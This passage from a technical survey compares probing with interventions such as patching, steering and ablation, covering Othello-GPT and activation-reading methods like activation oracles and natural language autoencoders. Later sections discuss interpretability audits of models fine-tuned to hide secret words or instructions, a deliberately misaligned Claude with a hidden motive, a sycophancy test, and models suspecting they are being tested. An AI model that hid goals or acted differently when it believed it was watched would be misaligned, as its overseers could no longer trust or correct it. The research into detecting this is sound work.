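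In the XOR network, the layer adds only h, which averages 0.2 over the four inputs. With h fixed at that value, the output becomes 2a + b − 1, which is −1, 0, 1 and 2 for (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). If outputs above 0.5 count as 1, the network is right for two of the four inputs. A new logistic probe trained with h fixed gets zero bits about a XOR b, the same as from the input alone, so this layer makes XOR linearly readable. Suppose a second layer copies the answer into another unit. Fixing that unit at its average doesn't change the probe's result, because the original answer is still in the stream, so the second layer only relays the feature.

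The choice of probe still matters. Adding a constant to x loses no information, so an unrestricted probe could compute XOR from a and b and would score 100% before and after the intervention.

The intervention can also mislead when an attention head only copies a feature from another position. In the "marinated lamb" example, replacing the head's output makes the feature unreadable at "lamb" even though the head didn't compute it. A researcher therefore has to probe the layer's input at every position, and count the feature as new only if the same kind of probe can't read it at any of them.

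The last step is to run the remaining layers and observe the network's behavior. Using f(x*) instead of an average allows a specific prediction. If layer 5 computes negation, replacing its output for "not terrible" with its output for "quite terrible" should make the network treat "not terrible" as bad without changing its other answers. If the feature stops being readable but behavior doesn't change, later layers either don't use the feature or get it another way. If behavior changes while the feature remains readable, the layer supplies something else that the behavior depends on.

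### Readable features that don't affect behavior

To test whether networks carry features they don't need, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with any decision. They trained others on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses. In one type of network, a probe for tense was right 82.8% of the time after past-tense training and 82.9% after mixed training, compared with 50% for guessing.

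Much of this came from the word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues used random word vectors, the scores fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance and almost equal. They also built an artificial task in which a network had to decide whether two strings started with the same letter, *a* or *b*. In half of the strings, they inserted a *c* at a random later position. The *c* was unrelated to the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance, though less accurately in smaller networks.

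Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared probing and patching at each layer of a 12-layer vision transformer. This kind of network divides an image into patches and keeps one vector for each patch, plus one for an extra position called CLS, which it uses to produce the final answer. Huang and Chang trained the network to count between one and ten black shapes on a grid, and it made no errors.

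They then took an image with two shapes, A and B, and made a copy without B. In early layers, moving B's activation from the two-shape run to the one-shape run changed the answer from 1 to 2, as adding B to the image would. In the middle layers, moving A's activation had the same effect, which is more surprising because A is in both images. A's patch must by then contain something about the total, although a linear probe could read the count from such patches only weakly. In the final layers, the probe was right more than 90% of the time, but moving A's activation had no effect.

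The count could also be decoded from the CLS vector before the vector affected the answer. A probe reached over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but replacing the vector changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that attention in the middle layers is still collecting information from the patches and writing it to CLS, which would overwrite the replacement. If so, replacing the vector there had no effect because the network then recomputed the count.

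They found the same patterns in 20 pairs of images, but in only one network. A shortage of data may also partly explain the weak probe scores in the middle layers, because each probe had about 750 training images and 768 entries per activation. The patches' lack of effect at the very end follows from the network's design, because nothing transfers information from the patches to CLS after the last attention step.

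Another way to test whether a readable direction matters is steering, which adds the direction to the activations and checks whether the output moves accordingly. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) steered six Pythia language models (160 million to 12 billion parameters) at eight points in their training, using tasks that were simple choices between answers. At each point, Xun trained a linear probe for the correct answer, pushed the residual stream along the probe's direction at one layer, and compared the effect with that of random pushes of the same size.

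The probe's AUC was at least 0.990 in every model from the first checkpoint, at 1,000 training steps, onward. Steering had no clear effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, meaning its result was within two standard deviations of the random pushes. Chance alone would put about two of the 48 outside that range. In four of the five outside it, steering moved the output away from the correct answer, and all four were within the first 2,000 steps.

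The early results are less surprising than they sound, because at step 1,000 the largest model's own output ranked answers barely better than chance (AUC 0.524), so it had not yet learned to use the information. By the end of training the AUC had risen to 0.909, but steering still had no effect. Xun reports that larger pushes had no effect either. In the two largest models, however, the noise exceeded the biggest effect found anywhere in the study. Xun's replication on two OLMo-2 models gave weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The models may also use the answer along a direction that the probe didn't find.

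In some cases, steering along a direction changes a model's behavior even though the direction is nearly useless as a probe. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) took the difference between Gemma's average activations for true and false statements. This direction had an AUC of only 0.596 as a probe, but steering along it changed Gemma's behavior. The directions that probed best, with an AUC of about 0.96, steered only weakly. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) similarly found that the best layer for reading a feature differed from the best layer for steering it.

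Probe accuracy may still help indicate which directions a model uses. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) deleted directions that predict whether a model will give in and change its answer. Deleting directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect, while deleting one with a score of 0.778 reduced the rate of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. This is only suggestive, because the paper tested one direction in each of three models. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) divided a probe's direction into separate features and found that the probe and the model relied on mostly different ones. Disabling the few they shared changed the model's output much more often than disabling those that only the probe used.

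### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A new disc flips any of the opponent's discs that lie in a straight line between it and another of the player's own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was a list of squares, such as "C4". It was not given the board or the rules. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

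A short program can replay the moves and work out the board, so the complete input determines the state of every square. We don't need a probe to establish that the information is present. It is very likely present even in the untrained network, since the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues implies that the vector at the latest move almost certainly identifies the entire game so far. Probes can show whether training makes the board easier to read.

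Li and colleagues trained probes to label each square as black, white or empty. The table gives the probes' error rates. For comparison, always guessing "empty" is wrong 47% of the time.

| Probe and network | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, untrained | 26.7% | 28.0% | 28.7% | 28.9% |
| Linear, trained | 21.9% | 20.6% | 22.2% | 23.1% |
| One hidden layer, untrained | 25.5% | 25.8% | 26.2% | 26.4% |
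| One hidden layer, trained | 11.3% | 3.4% | 1.7% | 4.6% |

The probe's hidden layer barely improves decoding from the untrained network, so the probe isn't computing the board from the moves by itself. Training must have made the board much easier to decode. Li and colleagues concluded that the trained network represents the board nonlinearly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that this depended on the labels. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" otherwise. Linear probes then reached 99.6% accuracy, while linear probes for black and white stayed at about 75%. (Their own baseline for an untrained network is hard to interpret, because its accuracy of 34% to 37% is below what always guessing "empty" would give.)

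The reason is the XOR problem again. A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is about to move, or if it is "yours" and white is about to move. Even if the network represents both facts linearly, no weighted sum of them gives the color. A probe with a hidden layer can compute it, so Li's nonlinear probes were doing a small part of the computation. The labels "mine" and "yours" also suit the task better, because the rules for a legal move are the same for both players.

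To test whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe classified one square as a different color. They edited the latest move's activations at layer 4 and every later layer. They then counted how many moves the network wrongly included or left out, compared with the legal moves on the altered board. The average fell from 2.68 errors without the edit to 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game can produce, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06, so the network wasn't just recalling similar games. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction at every layer, which cut the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc cut them from 2.73 to 0.02.

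These experiments are strong evidence that Othello-GPT uses its representation of the board. They don't show which layer computes it, because they edited the residual stream at many layers and overwrote whatever was there. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) reads the board after layer 5 because probes are accurate there. That accuracy is a good reason to read the board at that point, but it isn't evidence that layer 5 computes it.

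Later studies show that different layers compute different parts of the board state. Whether a square is empty is the easiest part, because a square stays occupied once someone has played on it, so attention only has to collect moves already in the input. The accuracy of Nanda and colleagues' probe for empty squares rose from 76.8% before the first attention step to 98.9% immediately after it, before the first MLP. They found that attention heads in that layer copy earlier moves to the current position, in a direction nearly opposite to the one that means "empty".

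Colors take more computation because discs flip. Some heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) traced one example in which attention in layer 2 assembled the state of six squares from the vectors at three moves. Lin and colleagues found a neuron in layer 1 that shifts B4, C4 and D4 toward "theirs" if somebody has just played A4 and B4 and C4 are occupied. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) extends their work.

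Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically by fitting small decision trees that predict a neuron's activity from the board state. The trees worked well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. Many of the rules detect a pattern that makes a particular move legal, such as a diagonal of the opponent's discs. They then set the neurons that detect one pattern to zero. As a control, they did the same in positions where the same move was legal because of a different pattern.

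For the 48 squares away from the center, the probability of the move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions with the pattern and in 0.76% of the control positions. The experiment comes close to the sharper test, because zeroing a neuron changes what its layer adds without changing the layer's input. The result shows that these neurons help turn the board into legal moves. But the probability usually fell much less, so other parts of the network must contribute to the same prediction.

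In the second half of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer of Othello-GPT than the complete board. A simpler rule may be enough when few squares are left. Editing the model's internal board still changed its predictions in these positions, with 0.11 errors after the edit compared with 1.99 without it. There is therefore no single answer to which layer computes the board, though there can be one for a particular square or pattern. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, also found the board layout in all seven language models they trained on the game, including models with other architectures.

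### Choosing directions by their effect

All of these experiments start with a feature that the researcher chose and labelled. The Jacobian lens, a 2026 method described in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, starts with the network's output instead. For every word in a model's vocabulary, it looks for the direction in a layer's activations that makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later.

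Suppose we nudge the residual stream h slightly at layer ℓ and position t. The change spreads through the remaining layers and shifts the final vector at that position and at later ones. A matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes how each entry of the final vector responds to each entry of the nudged one. The lens averages this matrix over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

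Multiplying an activation by J gives an estimate of its usual effect on the final vector. The model's own output step then converts the result into a score for every word:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J·h))

where W is the matrix that the model uses to turn its final vector into word scores. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and applies the output step directly, as if every layer stored words in the same format. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found vectors that make a model perform a task when added to its activations, even though the logit lens can't read the task there.

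When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the Jacobian lens showed "halfway" and "done" in the intermediate layers, though neither word was in the prompt or the answer. Since the lens uses no labels, it can't learn a feature from them the way a probe can. But it mostly finds concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is noisy and largely uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model.

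Averaging may be one reason for the weakness in early layers. In the XOR problem, changing a from 0 to 1 raises the answer by 1 if b is 0 and lowers it by 1 if b is 1. The average effect of a is zero, although the answer depends on a for every input. Early activations in a language model still have to pass through many such context-dependent steps. So if a word first appears in the lens at layer 20, an earlier layer may already have computed the concept in a form whose effect depends on the context.

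*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted linear probes to the directions that most strongly affect later layers. Their median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, while steering improved by a median of 17% in Llama and 118% in Gemma. Ordinary probes apparently put much of their weight on directions that predict the feature but have little effect on later layers.

### Unnatural activations and compensation

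An intervention can push a network into a state that never occurs in normal use, so the result may reveal little about how the network normally works. When we fixed h at 0.2 in the XOR network, the input (1, 1) produced the activation (1, 1, 0.2), which no real input produces, and the output was 2 instead of 0 or 1. The measured importance of a unit also depends on the value we replace it with. If we fix h at zero instead, the outputs are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the network is right for three of the four inputs rather than two.

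Taking the replacement value from a real input doesn't fully solve this. For the input (1, 0), h is 0.2, so patching that value into a run on (1, 1) gives the same impossible combination. Random edits of the same size, like those of Elazar and Xun, help show whether the damage is specific to the feature, but a random edit may disturb the network less than an edit along a direction the network uses heavily.

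Networks can also compensate for an intervention, which can make an important component look useless. In one game that Li and colleagues show in detail, they flipped a disc in Othello-GPT's activations at layer 5, and the next layer restored the original color. The new color lasted only after they repeated the edit at later layers, because earlier positions in the sequence still held information about the true board that attention could read again. Nanda and colleagues likewise had to edit several layers before the predictions changed. In *Stories in Space* (2026), the effect of steering a language model along a probe's direction at one layer disappeared within a few layers, while steering at a range of layers affected the output.

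If disabling a layer doesn't change behavior, that is only weak evidence that the layer doesn't compute the feature, because other parts of the network may take over from it. Probing directly after the disabled layer, before later layers can restore the feature, avoids part of this problem. To find out whether behavior depends on the feature, a researcher may have to disable the parts that could take over as well. These parts can be hard to find, because a backup may have no visible effect until the main component stops working.

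## When the probe is itself a language model

Each probe discussed so far answers one question, which the researcher fixes by choosing the labels. Since 2024, researchers have also used language models as probes, which take in another model's activations and answer questions about them in plain English. This is more convenient than training a new probe for every feature, but it makes the retina problem nearly as severe as it can be, because the probe can interpret text and has been trained on a lot of information about the world.

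Below, the target is the model under study, and the reader is the model that receives its activations. (Other names for the reader are verbalizer, decoder and oracle.)

### How a language model reads activations

The simplest method, Patchscopes, needs no training. It takes the target model's activation at one token and writes it over an activation in a copy of the model while the copy processes a prompt such as "The name of the city is". The copy then completes the sentence.

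LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, trains a language model to answer questions about a target model's activations. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, each training example consists of an activation, a question and an answer. The target model first processes a prompt that gives it some attribute, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate, so the researchers know the right answer to a question about the assistant's tone. Another language model writes the prompts, questions and answers.

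Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained readers on a wider range of tasks. Suppose a researcher has three activations from layer 18 of a model that has just read a movie review. The oracle's prompt is then "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", and each of the first three question marks holds a place for one activation. After the oracle's second layer, the software changes the vector at each of these positions:

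h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own vector, v is the target's activation, and the double bars denote a vector's length. The formula rescales v to the length of h before adding it to h. The oracle then runs as usual and writes its answer.

The training set has about a million examples of three kinds. Some are LatentQA's questions about system prompts, and some are yes/no questions from seven classification datasets. In the rest, the oracle receives the activations of up to 20 consecutive tokens and has to write the tokens that came before or after them. To score a trained oracle, researchers ask it questions with known answers and often use another language model to grade longer replies.

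Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for questions and answers. Their reader describes one activation in a few short paragraphs, and a second model, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training minimizes the reconstruction error:

loss = average ‖h − reconstruction(description of h)‖²

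For three Claude models, the reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance. But the loss doesn't distinguish a description of what the target computed from a description of what it read, and the descriptions sometimes quote the input word for word.

### Recovering the text and answering from it

In Leung's negation test, a linear probe on Gemma's embedding scored 50%. A language model used as the probe, given the embedding of every token, could recover the words "not terrible", interpret them itself, and correctly answer that the prompt is positive. It could do this at layer 0, before Gemma had done any processing, so its success at layer 10 would be little evidence about what layers 1 to 10 did.

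Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, call this "text inversion". They point out that about 600,000 of the oracle's training examples train it directly to reconstruct nearby text. Giving the oracle only one activation doesn't rule out text inversion in principle, since in many models the last token's vector almost certainly identifies the whole prompt.

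The answer may also come from the reader's own training. If the reader recovers the words "United States" and the question is about currency, it can answer "dollar" whether or not the target had retrieved that fact.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested for both problems. (This is not the Li group that trained Othello-GPT.) They used six sets of questions from earlier papers, such as which country a food comes from or which company makes a product. As a baseline, they gave the same language model the input text and the question, but no activations. The table shows average accuracy over the six sets.

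| | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Reader trained on LatentQA | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

So these benchmarks can't show that a reader extracts anything from the target beyond the target's input. Llama's reader did beat the text-only model on athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76) and positions (0.66 against 0.59), but it lost on foods (0.45 against 0.58).

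Li and colleagues then checked whether the activations contain enough of the text for this to work. They trained another copy of Llama to rebuild the input from the activations at layer 15, using 8.8 million passages from a web-search dataset. An ordinary Llama that saw only the rebuilt text averaged 0.64 on the six sets, and the trained reader averaged 0.61 at the same layer. The trained reader scored higher on the two athlete sets. Given only one token's activation, the rebuilt-text method averaged about 0.3 and Patchscopes about 0.1 at that layer. Text recovery is therefore enough to explain most of the readers' scores, though these results don't prove that the readers recover the text.

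*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) turns these two steps into a method. One model rebuilds the input text without seeing any question, and a separate model answers from the rebuilt text. People can then check the text behind each answer. But the method is designed only to recover the input, so we can't expect it to reveal what the target computed from that input.

### Facts that only the target knows

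If only the target knows a fact, the reader can't get it from the text or from memory. Li and colleagues invented people, fine-tuned the target on biographies of them, and asked the reader about their countries, favorite foods and four other attributes. They made three versions of this test, called PersonaQA. In one, the attributes fit what a person's name suggests. In another, they shuffled the attributes among people, and in the third, they made up both the names and the attributes. These are averages over the six attributes for Llama:

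| Version | Text only | Trained reader | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the name | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Attributes shuffled | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Names and attributes made up | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Patchscopes makes one attempt per reader layer, so it can name a common sport or game by luck. When the target had learned the shuffled facts, the reader's answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones, apparently because the reader was guessing from the name.

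The facts may not have been readable in the activations, so the zeros don't show that the readers failed to use available information. In a larger version of the test, with at most ten possible values per attribute, a logistic probe averaged only 0.25.

A reversed test gives stronger evidence. Li and colleagues trained the reader on the made-up facts and gave it activations from a target that had not been trained on them. The reader averaged 0.27, compared with 0.24 when the target had been trained on the facts too. Some of the correct answers may be lucky guesses from a short list of values, but the target wasn't trained on that list either, so the list must have come from the reader.

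Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled test with their oracles, which had never seen activations from a fine-tuned model. Accuracy was about 14% for three open models, compared with 5% for readers without training. It was 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5, but the extra training data made no clear difference for that model. Because the input contained only a name, the improvement on the open models suggests that training taught the oracles to extract information that was not in the text.

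They also used 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, the target received a hidden instruction in base64, a standard way of encoding text, and the oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time. This result is less convincing because an oracle that recovered the encoded text could have decoded it without the target's help.

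When a model is fine-tuned to hide a secret word, the input is the same whichever word it hides, so the mutual information between the input and the word is zero. The word enters through the fine-tuned weights, which are a second route into the later layers, like the extra wire in the XOR network.

Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest version of this test in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. They fine-tuned four models to hide a word, with a separate copy of each model for "moon", "ship" and "snow", which gave twelve targets. The readers came from autoencoders trained on the original models. On identical prompts, the reader named the target's hidden word at 12% to 25% of token positions, and a word hidden by one of the other targets at no more than 2.8%. Neither text recovery nor the reader's own knowledge can explain this difference.

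Natural language autoencoders therefore pass this control. Each reader used activations from a single layer about two thirds of the way through its target model, so the word must have entered the activations by that layer, but the result doesn't show which layer introduced it. Training a model to hide one word may also leave an unusually obvious trace. Ordinary chat made up 90% of the training data for Karvonen and colleagues' secret-word models to reduce this risk.

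Subtracting one model's activations from another's on the same prompt can remove much of what the text contributes. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompt through each secret-keeping model and its original version, then gave the probe the difference between their activations. The probe recovered the secret word for most of the secret-keeping models.

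A more ambitious test lacks this control. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an auditing agent found the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned Claude Haiku 3.5 in 12% to 15% of attempts with an autoencoder, and in under 3% without one. But the autoencoder started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its reader had the motive in its weights, like the reader in Li and colleagues' reversed test. The motive could therefore have come from the reader instead of the activations, which may not matter to an auditor but does matter to anyone trying to locate it in the target. Autoencoders for a later layer mentioned some of the odd behaviors the motive caused but not the motive itself, which is some evidence that the activations matter.

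### Comparing with a reader of the text

Most questions people want to ask about a model don't involve planted secrets, so researchers compare the reader with a language model that gets the text instead. Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle why Qwen3 32B was about to change course in its written reasoning. At about 2,300 such points, about 10% of the answers were specific and correct. About 5% remained after they removed those a language model could get right from the preceding text.

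The oracle did worse when asked what Qwen3 was withholding about topics the Chinese government censors. An ordinary copy of Qwen given the transcript did about as well on most prompts, and sometimes better. The oracle revealed censored facts more readily when it received no activations. Because it was built from Qwen3, it already contained the facts, and its training had apparently made it less likely to withhold them.

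*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) argues that some tests have been unfair to oracles. On a similar task with Qwen3-8B, the original oracle's explanations scored 1.26 out of 5 when it got only the last activation and 2.10 when it got the last 50 tokens. Qwen3-8B scored less than 2.10 with the full text. The paper also found that oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" to everything. On one sycophancy test, the oracle's accuracy was 0.50, but its AUC was 0.83, so its probabilities still separated the cases.

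Bauer and colleagues changed the training questions to discourage text inversion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits a target's written reasoning in two, then writes a question about the second part that is hard to answer from the first part's text but might be answerable from the first part's activations. They replaced LatentQA's questions with these, which raised the oracle's score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. Further changes, such as using five layers instead of one, raised it to 0.435.

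A question that can be answered from the target's activations may be hard to answer from the text, but it is possible in principle, because anyone with the text and a copy of the target could compute the activations. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) therefore tests what the target, Qwen3-8B, can report for itself. It asks the model questions such as what an essay author's native language is, in 32 phrasings, and gives it either the essay or the probe's descriptions of a few activations.

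Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, argues that reading activations can beat reading the transcript only on claims that the transcript doesn't settle. An autoencoder's descriptions of activations can be unreliable even on claims the transcript does settle. Denamganaï used one autoencoder's reconstructor to test which description best fitted an activation. The right description fitted better than descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But it fitted better than a copy with one false claim in only 60% of 35 cases, too small a sample to distinguish that result from chance.

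### Changing the activations but not the text

Researchers can also keep the words the same and check whether the reader's answer changes when the activations do. Jakkli and colleagues gave Qwen3 32B math problems with and without a necessary fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. They found 54 neutral phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that appeared in the model's reasoning in both cases. The oracle read the activations over each phrase and gave the same classification in 53 of the 54 pairs. It never identified the missing fact. A reader could have passed this test by recovering the whole prompt, but the oracle failed, so it was apparently relying on the few words nearest to the activations.

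In another experiment, a different mistake was inserted earlier in the reasoning, but the words at the point of reading were kept the same. Whenever the oracle correctly updated its answer, it repeated a keyword from just before the point of reading.

The oracle did better when the target was steered toward talking like a pirate. At low steering strength, the output hardly changed, and the oracle detected the shift but a language model reading the output did not. So an oracle can respond to more than text. However, steering puts the concept directly into the activations, which makes it easier to detect than something the target inferred.

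Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed activations by editing the reader's descriptions of them. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its system prompt indicated a reward for even ones. Opus usually gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one activation, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the activation. Opus gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change. This is evidence that Opus uses the direction corresponding to those words. It doesn't show that the reader recovered anything beyond the text, since the prompt stated the reward.

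They also used descriptions to estimate how often Opus suspects, without saying so, that it is being tested. The descriptions mentioned testing more often on safety tests than in ordinary use, and generally less often after the researchers made the prompts more realistic. But the text differs in both comparisons, and a reader that recovered it could infer that a scenario looked staged. Steering Opus toward or away from the idea of being tested raised or lowered the number of mentions, but the steered model wrote new responses, so the text changed again. Running the same transcript through the steered and unsteered models would show whether steering changes the descriptions when the text stays the same.
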